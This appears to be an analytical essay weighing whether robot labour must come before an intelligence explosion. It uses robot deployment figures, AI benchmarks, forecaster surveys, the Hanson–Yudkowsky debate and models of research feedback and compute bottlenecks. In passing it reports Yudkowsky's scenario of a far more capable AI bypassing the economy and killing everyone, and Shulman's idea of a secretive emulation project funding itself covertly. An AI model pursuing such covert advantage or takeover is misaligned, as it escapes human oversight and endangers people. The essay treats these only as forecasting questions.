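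Humanoids at the ZhaoFeng factory take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. Epoch AI suggests that a robot can make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day. At ZhaoFeng that would just about be enough, since a robot taking 37.5 seconds per part could load 1,920 parts in 20 hours, as many as a skilled worker loads in an eight-hour shift. But Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, and even a robot three times slower would do less than seven hours of human work in 20 hours.

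ZhaoFeng's robots have worked far less than 20 hours a day. City News Service reports that in a year they ran for around 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts. These seem to be totals for all the robots. If so, one skilled worker could have loaded 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or a little over six weeks. The robots' success rate is above 98%, but at 1,920 parts a day, a 98% rate would leave 38 failures for somebody to fix.

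A fixed robot arm can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, but it can't easily adapt when the line switches to a different product, so smaller manufacturers often load parts by hand. Humanoid robots can be worth using for this work because they are more flexible, and the 15 at the ZhaoFeng factory handle more than ten types of part. City News Service doesn't expect humanoids to do more technical car-making jobs, such as welding, painting and assembling wiring, for at least another eight years.

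The American company Agility Robotics has published much more detailed figures, because it had to file them with the securities regulator before listing on the stock market. Its robot Digit mostly moves containers in warehouses and factories. Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that Digit has worked 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, which is about 31 years of full-time work for one person. In 2025, Agility had $1.8 million in sales and an operating loss of $140 million.

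Even these sales overstate the demand. More than half of the revenue came from five robots bought by one of Agility's own investors, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agility Robotics al Nasdaq*. DonanımHaber's *İlk kez bir insansı robot şirketi halka arz oldu* reports revenue of only about $174,000 in the first half of 2026. Agility also has an order worth over $300 million for its next model. According to GeekWire, the order is for 1,000 robots over three years, comes from a single undisclosed customer and depends on Agility meeting certain milestones.

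Agility plans to charge about $102,000 a year for a robot with software and maintenance, plus a $25,000 deployment fee. A hand packer costs $49,000 a year, so the robot would have to replace at least two people to pay for itself. Agility also plans slower growth than labour from factories would need. It projects about 800 robots in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. Between 2030 and 2035, the number would double only about every two years and nine months.

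The capacity to manufacture humanoid robots is growing much faster than the paid work they do. Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Tesla has started early production of its Optimus robot and plans to ship to customers in 2027. Elon Musk says Tesla has installed most of a production line that could make a million robots a year, and that reaching this rate will probably take a year or longer. If each robot could do the work of four people, as Binder assumes for his future robots, a year's output at that rate could do the work of four million people, about 0.1% of the human workforce.

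The Chinese company PrimeBOT doubled its cumulative output of personal robots from 5,000 to 10,000 in two weeks, according to Global Times. That is about 360 robots a day. At the same rate, the next doubling would take four weeks and the one after that eight. Hanson's explosion would require the robots to build more factories, which these robots can't do.

If good control software arrives when factories can already make millions of robots a year, it could go straight into new robots and perhaps into existing ones. Manual work could then be automated sooner after human-level AI than Davidson and Hadshar suggest, because they expect the first few million robots to take years to make. But companies may not keep adding factory capacity if customers don't find paid work for the robots. The warehouse operator GXO, for example, intends to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, but only if trials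 that start in 2027 go well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

### How much remote work can AI do?

AI is also a long way from doing all office work. The Remote Labor Index, published by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent in the original test produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. Companies have released much better models since then, so this figure doesn't measure what AI could do in late 2026.

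AI does much better on the tasks that people actually give it. Anthropic's Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude, estimates how often the model succeeds at real requests. The Decoder reports that when other software sends the request, Claude succeeds at roughly 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. The success rate falls to 50% for tasks of about three and a half hours. In the chat version, where users can correct Claude along the way, it would fall to 50% only for tasks of around 19 hours.

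The two studies conflict less than they seem to. People mostly give Claude tasks they think it can do, while the Remote Labor Index uses whole projects that nobody chose for their suitability for AI. Errors also add up over a project. A project of seven tasks, each with an independent 60% chance of success, would succeed only about 3% of the time if nobody corrected the mistakes.

Anthropic finds that Claude can do large parts of some jobs, including data entry and database design, even after accounting for how often it succeeds. An office can use an AI that does only part of a job, or fails fairly often, as long as a person can check the results quickly. A failed draft wastes a few minutes. But a factory pays most of a robot's cost in advance, and a failure can stop the production line. This would help explain why AI is spreading through office work much faster than through manual work.

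Physical work seems to be getting automated later than office work, except for the repetitive work that factories set up for robots long ago. The evidence that automation is being used later for physical work is much stronger than the evidence on how long the lag will last once AI can do the remaining office work. The length of the lag matters more for labour from factories, and almost nobody has data on it.

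### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers seem to offer an answer, because they include separate questions about tasks and occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes a survey of 2,778 researchers that AI Impacts ran in late 2023. Some of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labor"), and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116.

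Both questions cover manual work, so this gap of 69 years is not evidence that manual work will be automated later. Machines that can do every task can fix pipes and lay bricks. Since an occupation consists of tasks, those machines should also be able to do every occupation, so the second date should not be much later than the first. Some respondents may have allowed for slow adoption, although they were told to consider what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt.

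The survey's question order and wording probably explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, people gave dates for particular ones, including truck driver and surgeon, and named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may have led them to choose a later date for the whole set. The word "task" may also suggest something short and well defined, while "occupation" suggests everything a person does in a working life. The forecasts are also not very stable, since the same two questions had given 2060 and 2164 a year earlier, a gap 35 years wider.

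Forecasts for particular kinds of work are more useful for judging which will be automated first. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reports a 2016 survey in which researchers expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving a truck by 2027, working in retail by 2031, writing a bestselling book by 2049 and working as a surgeon by 2053. They put truck driving 22 years ahead of writing a bestselling book, so they did not expect all desk work to come first. Language models were writing good school essays by 2023, but people still drive nearly all trucks near the end of 2026.

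## Must labour from factories come before an intelligence explosion?

Hanson argues for his order in one sentence near the end of *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. If an intelligence explosion has to wait for machines at least as smart as people, he reasons, then it also has to wait for labour from factories. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. An intelligence explosion needs machines at least as smart as people.
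2. Machines that smart can replace almost all workers.
3. Factories can make these machines about as fast as they make other capital.
4. An economy that can manufacture its workers grows far faster than today's.

Even if all four are true, they only show that labour from factories becomes possible no later than an intelligence explosion. For the growth jump to come first, Hanson needs another premise, which he doesn't state:

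5. Machines replace most workers before the intelligence explosion gets far.

The earlier sections support the claims about manufacturing and growth, except that the number of machine workers would probably double about once a year at first, not once a month. At that pace, machine workers would take about twelve years to spread through the economy instead of one, which leaves much more time for an intelligence explosion to happen first. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on what "as smart as people" means and on how fast machines would spread.

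### How smart is "as smart as people"?

The phrase has to mean the same thing in both premises that use it. Machines must match people at nearly everything to replace almost all workers, but they may only have to match the people who develop AI to start an intelligence explosion. If so, an explosion could begin with machines that design excellent AI systems but can't run a kitchen, and Hanson's argument wouldn't apply to them. The next section covers whether AI could learn to do AI research without also learning most other work.

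Hanson expects a single standard because he thinks intelligence consists of many separate skills, so a machine that innovates well across many fields would need good versions of most of them. In the passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reproduces, he adds that intelligence isn't vastly more productive in research than in other tasks. If he is right, a machine smart enough for research would also be valuable elsewhere. But a claim about how useful intelligence is in different jobs doesn't show that all the jobs are equally hard to automate.

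Yudkowsky agrees that an explosion has a minimum requirement. In a 2008 post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he writes that a weak AI would make no progress if it tried to improve itself, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. But he requires only that the AI understand its own design well enough to improve it, not that it be able to do jobs such as nursing or plumbing.

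Cost can also separate the two events, because the most expensive workers are the first ones worth replacing, and AI researchers are among them. Suppose a machine that can do any job costs $200 an hour to run. Using it to replace an AI researcher who costs $500 an hour would save money, but using it to replace a warehouse worker who costs $30 would not. If the machine's running cost halves every year, it becomes cheaper than the warehouse worker only in the third year.

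### Brain emulation

Hanson's argument works best for whole-brain emulation, the technology in *The Age of Em*. Engineers would scan a particular person's brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working copy. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson called this the AI scenario he understood best.

An emulation can work as soon as it runs properly, because it has the skills of the person scanned. A copy of a tax lawyer, for example, knows tax law. The engineers don't have to understand how the brain produces these skills, just as someone can copy a recording without being able to read music. An emulation would also have much of the physical skill that AI trained on office work lacks. A copied plumber would have decades of experience moving a body, so it would probably need only a reasonably good robot body and some practice.

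Brains could be emulated without a theory of intelligence, but without one the emulations would be hard to improve, because nobody would know which parts of the brain to change. Emulations could therefore replace workers for some time before anyone worked out how to make them smarter. Yudkowsky largely accepted this in the debate. He described emulations as people in silicon instead of carbon, and he saw Hanson's scenario as more of the same at a higher speed, not as an intelligence explosion.

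They disagreed about how long emulations would stay that way. Hanson expected engineers to make emulations cheaper by several orders of magnitude, mostly by trying shortcuts and checking that the copy stayed sane. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it mad would know enough to upgrade it too. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably be far more detailed than necessary, so the early savings would come from leaving out the excess.

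Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, raised a more serious problem for Hanson's order. When an emulation costs less to run than an engineer's wage, the project that built it can use copies of its own engineers to improve the software. Shulman describes the result with a simple equation:

ds/dt = h·e(s)

Here s is the knowledge gathered so far, measured in years of research work, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Better knowledge raises e, which adds researchers. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at a steady pace, and ten times as much hardware makes it double ten times as often. If e rises faster than s, the doublings come faster and faster, and if it rises more slowly, they eventually slow down.

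Even the slowing case can produce a large burst of progress. Suppose 1,000 engineers have worked for ten years, the project then gets enough hardware to run a million copies, and knowledge has to quadruple for efficiency to double. In the following year, the human engineers alone would make emulations about 5% more efficient. The copies would make them about 51 times more efficient, because each improvement lets the same hardware run more copies. The year after, efficiency would only about double. The real burst would be smaller, because this example leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and assumes a million copies can divide up the work as well as a thousand people can.

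By Hanson's own account, the project would have time for this. He expects it to take months or years for regulators to approve emulations, for sellers to learn how to market them and for firms to reorganise around them. Shulman quotes this passage and suggests that the project could meanwhile fund itself by selling music, games and books online without revealing who made them.

Hanson replied that Shulman had overlooked opportunity cost. An hour that an emulation spends on research costs the project whatever a customer would have paid for it. Hanson argued that rivals with money can pay for research too, so the leader gains no special advantage. Yudkowsky objected that the leader gets its emulations at wholesale prices while everyone else pays retail. Hanson answered that if buying from yourself were such an advantage, firms would merge into giant cooperatives, but conglomerates are usually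 less efficient than smaller firms.

Hanson's reply is reasonable once emulations are on the market, but it concerns which firm gets ahead, which doesn't affect the order of events. If every firm can rent emulated engineers, the whole industry could go through Shulman's burst together, perhaps before most offices have replaced anybody. Emulation therefore satisfies the premises about ability very well, but the argument still depends on the premise about spread.

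Emulation also differs from today's AI systems, which learn from text and other data and acquire some human skills years before others. Because these systems don't start with all of a worker's abilities, they give less support to the claim that a machine smart enough to improve AI could also replace almost everybody.

### How long would replacement take?

Binder has estimated how quickly an economy could change over to machine labour once human-level AI exists. His doubling time of about a year is for an economy that already produces mostly machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy produces too little of these, and too much of other things such as restaurant meals, to grow that fast, so the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take to shift production towards them.

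Binder begins with a simplified case. Investors put a share f of today's yearly output Y into a fully automated sector each year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate g. After t years its capital is

K = (f·Y/g)·(e^(g·t) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output needs v dollars of capital, this happens after

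t = (1/g)·ln(1 + g·v/f)

years. About 13% of American output now goes into equipment, housing and other structures. If investors redirected all of it, Binder calculates that output would double in about five years. If they put in only 0.1% of output, it would take about twelve. Investing 130 times less only a little more than doubles the wait, because the sector soon does most of its own investing.

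His fuller model divides the US economy into 71 sectors. An imaginary planner decides how much each sector produces and where to build new capacity, while people keep consuming as much as they do now. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because it is small today compared with what fast growth needs. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly, because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder uses their output as a rough measure of the size of the economy, since everything else needs energy. The table gives the time from full automation, including the cost of robots and computing.

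| Assumptions | Utilities double | Utilities quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| Current hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Emergency hours | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Emergency hours, half of output saved, half-year building delays | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Emergency hours, 30% of output saved, one-year building delays | 6.7 years | more than 10 years |

Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the factories that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down shops and offices for their parts saves a few months at most. In Binder's 2026 article, overall production takes "several years" to double, while electricity takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

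In the model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth if plants run on emergency hours. If each robot does the work of four people, as Binder assumes, 20 million robots could do the work of 80 million. Physical work takes up about 46% of American working hours, the equivalent of roughly 76 million workers. So it would take about four years to build enough robots to do the physical work Americans do today, even with a planner in charge and working robots available from the start.

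Growth could be slower than in Binder's model, because his planner invests perfectly from the first day, which real investors won't do, and early automated building sites would probably have long delays. It could also be faster, because the model starts from today's economy, and companies may have already built large robot factories by the time human-level AI arrives. The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The times in the table are therefore better read as what a determined effort could achieve than as a forecast.

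AI's capacity grows much faster. By Trammell and Korinek's figures, the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every ten months, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI algorithms become twice as efficient every year or less. Together, these trends mean that the amount of AI work the world's chips can do would double about every five and a half months. Over 4.3 years, while American electricity output doubled once, it would grow about 700-fold. New chips need electricity and buildings too, so growth in computing might slow well before then. Better algorithms alone would still increase the work that existing chips can do twentyfold over the same period.

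These trends measure how much work AI can do, not how smart it is, and they exclude any speedup from AI improving itself. An older forecast by Davidson, described in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, deals with ability more directly. He expected about three years to pass between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. Even in the fastest case in the table, electricity would not have doubled by then.

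So the unstated premise looks doubtful. Machines could replace most workers first only if the explosion took many years to develop or started long after human-level AI arrived. Hanson expects AI to improve gradually, but his best-known arguments are about a narrower question.

### Could one small team outgrow the world?

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2008 debate on whether one small project could improve its AI so fast that it overtook everyone else. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps its improvements secret and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this could work.

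The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about many things, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few important insights, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

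Hanson also expected ideas to leak between competitors, because companies buy from the same suppliers, follow shared standards and learn from each other's products. He thought such leaks were why early farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads over their neighbours than humans had gained over other animals. In a race to build brain emulations, he didn't expect the leading project to be much more than a year ahead.

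In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson argues that the overall architecture of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years, and that better hardware seemed to drive progress in algorithms. He thinks brains resemble cities or economies, where a mass of useful detail matters more than the general plan, so a single brilliant change of design would not be enough to overtake the world.

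When the philosopher Nick Bostrom based much of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) on a similar scenario, Hanson asked how one project could become better at improving software than everyone else combined. If better software makes further improvements easier, it does so for the project's rivals too. A project that hides its work can stop others from copying it, but also gives up the income from selling it. Hanson made a partial exception for emulations, where he could imagine a sudden gain because an emulation that almost works isn't much use.

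Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team lacked the most important ingredient, because its tools helped people write software but didn't change their brains. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, he compares this with evolution, which produced better animals while natural selection itself hardly changed. Science and writing have likewise improved what people do with their brains without redesigning the brains. He thinks an AI that can rewrite its own program would be a break with all previous history, because it could improve the part that does the improving.

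For this reason Yudkowsky also rejected Hanson's forecast of an economy doubling every month. He thought it was far too slow for a self-improving AI with advanced manufacturing, and far too fast for a smaller innovation such as a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. Such drugs might shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years. On his view, the doubling time depends on which innovation comes next, so we can't infer it from past growth modes.

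Hanson answered that an AI's freedom to change itself doesn't give it the wisdom to make useful changes. He also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If improvements to thinking mattered most, writing should have caused one of the great jumps. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few farmers could write, and what people wrote did little to help farming. Yudkowsky replied that farming mattered because it fed many more people, who could then specialise and build cities, and that writing came later. This reply reconciles his theory with the example but makes the theory harder to test.

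Hanson is more convincing about secrecy and small teams, since Yudkowsky offers little evidence that one project could stay far ahead for long. But this doesn't settle whether labour from factories must come before an intelligence explosion. An explosion could occur across a whole industry, with firms copying each other's discoveries and all improving quickly. The leaks Hanson describes would even help this happen. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, describes a milder version in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He rejects the idea of a lone genius machine, but expects working AI to attract money and talent, which would speed up results and attract still more money. He compares this to aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations.

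Hanson's and Yudkowsky's forecasts were also less opposed than their debate suggests. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that, as far as he knew, neither he nor Yudkowsky claimed that a fully self-improving AI would be the next big innovation. Yudkowsky could have accepted that an economy of brain emulations would come first and an intelligence explosion later.

### Would weaker AI transform the economy first?

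In 2018, Paul Christiano gave a different reason to expect early economic change. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be extremely useful, so the economy should start growing much faster before the most powerful systems exist.

Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts notes that he also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with less than 5% now. Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", but in Bostrom's terms it would be moderate, because Bostrom reserves "slow" for changes that take decades or centuries.

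A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could still take most people by surprise. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for people and that its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, total output grows as follows:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
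| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

If AI produces only about 1% of output at the beginning and its output triples each year, total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little human growth makes up the difference. Output then doubles again in the fifth year, so the economy just passes Christiano's test. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the economy would grow by only about an eighth in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and it would fail the test. To pass from this starting point, AI output can grow no faster than roughly threefold a year.

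In reply, Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but doubts that it will have almost as much effect (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argues that a small technical improvement can cross a threshold and make a large practical difference. For example, an hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did. DeepMind's first AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 did it well enough to start replacing other methods.

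He also thinks laws and institutions would keep the effects of weaker AI from showing up in economic statistics. He points out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time went on bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly speed up the process. He expects output to keep growing at about 5% a year until a far more capable AI bypasses the ordinary economy, for example by building tiny self-copying factories, and kills everyone within seconds. World output would then never double in four years.

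The two also disagree about what the difference between people and chimpanzees shows. Chimpanzees have brains very similar to ours but have built nothing like an economy. Christiano thinks this is because evolution wasn't selecting them for economic usefulness, whereas AI companies work hard to make each system useful. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison proves that a fairly small change in design can make a mind capable in many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson instead suggests that people pulled ahead mainly by sharing what they learned, which may require only a small difference in brains once a species is just capable enough to do it.

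The record of AI so far supports Christiano on usefulness. Systems well short of human level already write code and translate documents for paying customers, so they are not in the position of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky has a stronger case about output. A robot may be able to do a job for years before it is cheap enough to use, and most of the physical economy has hardly changed. But besides slow adoption, his ending requires an AI that can do without mines, power stations and ordinary factories, and nobody has built the kind of tiny factory he has in mind.

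Without such a shortcut, the build-out in *The AI Industrial Explosion* would pass Christiano's test. Utilities double in about four years on current hours, and with today's methods they would never quite double in one year. But Binder assumes technology stays the same in the meantime, and in his 2026 article he expects this assumption to fail within a few doublings, when AI minds vastly outnumber human ones and start changing how production works.

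A four-year doubling of world output wouldn't prove Hanson right either. In the table above, people still produce half of all output when the first doubling is complete. Christiano's argument requires AI to be widely useful before it is overwhelmingly powerful, but Hanson's labour from factories requires machines that can replace almost everyone. Output could double in four years and an intelligence explosion could follow while millions of people still did jobs that no machine could do.

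## Could AI research be automated before most other work?

If AI could take over AI research while people still did most other jobs, an intelligence explosion could begin before labour arrived from factories. But if AI research needs nearly every ability that other jobs need, by the time AI could do that research, it could also do most office work.

Even if AI research is automated before most other work, an intelligence explosion might not follow. The automated researchers could run out of easy discoveries, or out of chips to test their ideas on.

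### Why AI research might come first

AI research happens almost entirely on computers. Someone has an idea for making training cheaper, writes the code, tries it on a small model, reads the results and decides whether to try it on a larger one. Language models are already good at the middle steps. Reed (2026) explains in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this is because a program is itself text, so a model that learns to predict code learns to do the work. For most other jobs, the available text only describes the work. There are plenty of articles about negotiating with investors, for example, but hardly any complete records of people doing it.

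Computers can also check much of the work. They can detect whether a training run crashes and measure whether a new method reaches a given score with less computing. A hundred bad ideas use up some computing time, but one good idea can make up for them all, so AI researchers can rely on trial and error in a way surgeons can't. The checks are far from perfect, though. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test.

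AI companies are also unusually well placed to automate AI research. They employ the researchers, own years of records of code changes and experiments, and don't need a licence or a customer's permission. A company might also think it wasteful to pay people to automate insurance claims this year if automated researchers could do it more cheaply next year. Reed thinks this is a poor bet, but he agrees that the industry is making it. That choice makes it more likely that AI research will be automated before other work.

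### The case for broad automation first

Erdil and Barnett argue that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work. They estimate that American labour productivity grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and that private and public research together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly 20%. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest came from better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so replacing ordinary workers would be worth far more.

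This is a good argument about where AI will earn money, but it is weak evidence about which work AI will take over first. An AI company could earn nearly all its revenue from office work and still automate its own research before its customers had automated their offices. The 20% figure also covers all research, from drugs to jet engines, so we can't use it to estimate how much faster AI would improve if AI did AI research.

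Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is hard to automate. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do, taken from the O*NET database, and judged that only six, including just one of the five most important, need abstract reasoning alone. They then had a language model sort the tasks of 12 research occupations and found the same general pattern. Much of the work needs physical presence or the ability to operate complicated software over a long project. They conclude that an AI able to do all of this could already do a large share of ordinary jobs.

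Critics reply that AI research is very different from laboratory science. Medical scientists handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples and use electron microscopes, while people who develop AI do none of this. This is a strong reply to the part of the argument about physical work. But medical scientists also plan and direct studies, and AI researchers have to do the same. They may spend months on a project, remember what has already failed, and decide when to give up. An AI that can do this could probably also run a marketing campaign or prepare a company's accounts.

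Erdil also argues, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*AGI is still 30 years away*), that people tend to reduce a job to its most obvious task, as if travel agents only booked flights, and so underestimate how much an AI must learn to replace somebody. AI researchers who spend most of their day writing code could look much easier to replace than they are.

AI could therefore plausibly take over AI research well before manual work. It is less likely to become capable of research long before office work, because both need long-term planning. But it could still actually take over research well before office work, because AI companies can start using a new system internally on the day it works.

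### The software feedback loop

In the software feedback loop, as in Shulman's example of emulated engineers, halving the computing power that each automated researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. But later gains usually take more work, because developers have already found some of the easy ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

The loop speeds up if each doubling of all the research done so far yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. Economists call the number of efficiency doublings the return to research. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the last. With a return of one, there are also twice as many researchers, so the next doubling of research takes the same time. With a return of two, efficiency and the number of researchers rise fourfold, so it takes half as long. With a return of one half, there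 are only 1.4 times as many researchers, so it takes 1.4 times as long.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of this return and adds a new one. The last column shows what each central estimate would mean if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

| Software studied | Return to research | Range | Time for each doubling of research, compared with the last |
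|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 12% longer |
| AI on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 5% shorter |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 13% shorter |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 16% shorter |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 46% shorter |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above one. In the other cases, the data are consistent with the loop either speeding up or slowing down. Even if the return were slightly above one, the explosion would be very gradual at first, with each doubling only a little faster than the one before.

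Tadepalli thinks this return is only half of the problem, because more copies of an AI don't help with a task that it can't do. The usual formula implies that enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and he finds this implausible. His model therefore has two conditions. AI has to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and it has to keep taking over tasks that still need people. If its efficiency grows too slowly, there are too few AI researchers, and if it takes over tasks too slowly, the research has to wait for people.

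For the efficiency condition, Tadepalli estimates that the work AI can do with a given amount of computing grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. Comparing the two growth rates gives the return of 1.07. For the other condition, he uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He calculates that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining research work with each doubling, which gives a return of 3.45, far above the required return.

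The second result looks too optimistic. It assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests. But choosing which idea to pursue may take an experienced researcher only an hour and still be among the last things AI learns to do well.

When Tadepalli varies all his inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. In another 37% of cases, the only obstacle is that efficiency grows too slowly. Existing estimates of that growth differ by a factor of about ten, more than for any other input. His model leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could make an explosion more likely, and the chips needed for experiments,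 which could prevent one.

### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. Erdil and Barnett expect this to stop a software explosion early, and they point out that computing for experiments and software efficiency have both been growing three- to fourfold a year. To see how much a shortage would matter, economists use a formula for the speed of progress Y:

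Y = (a·K^r + (1−a)·L^r)^(1/r)

Here K is the computing available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, both set to 1 today. The share a measures how much progress currently depends on computing. The number r describes how easily labour can replace computing, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−r). If r is negative, the elasticity is below 1, and L^r shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1, unlimited researchers can then raise the speed of progress only to

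a^(1/r)

times today's. Davidson works through this formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 reply to Erdil and Barnett. He sets a at 0.5. With r = −0.2, the maximum is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's speed. Erdil and Barnett mention an elasticity of 0.7, which other economists measured between labour and capital in American manufacturing. This makes r about −0.43 and the maximum about 5. (Davidson gets 6, because he rounds r to −0.4.)

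The table shows how much faster progress would become as the amount of research labour grows.

| Elasticity | r | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

The elasticity hardly affects the answer if labour increases tenfold, but almost entirely determines it if labour increases a millionfold. The disagreement about chips is therefore mostly about how far an explosion could go, and much less about whether automated research would speed up progress at the start.

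Even a maximum speed-up of 5 would at first allow about five years of progress in one year. Progress would then slow, because later discoveries are harder and the researchers could not speed up any further to compensate. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that with an elasticity below 1 and a fixed stock of chips, an explosion can occur only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have started one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

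The maximum also depends on a, which gets less attention than r. If companies spend sensibly, each input's share of the cost roughly shows how much progress depends on it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. This suggests a is closer to two thirds than a half. The maximum then falls from 32 to about 8 for r = −0.2, and from 5 to under 3 for an elasticity of 0.7. For research in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses American data in which labour makes up about 70% of spending. AI research may need less physical work than other science, but it seems to depend more on its equipment.

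A survey that Patel describes suggests that AI research depends less on computing power than Davidson's formula implies with a = 0.5 and r = −0.2. AI researchers said that with a thirtieth of the computing power they would make about a third as much progress, whereas the formula predicts about a seventh. Erdil replies that a single researcher who loses chips can still use everyone else's discoveries, so the answers don't show what would happen if the whole industry had less computing power.

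### Why r is so hard to measure

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies bought. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by buying far more computing per employee. The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They give an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that chips set no limit.

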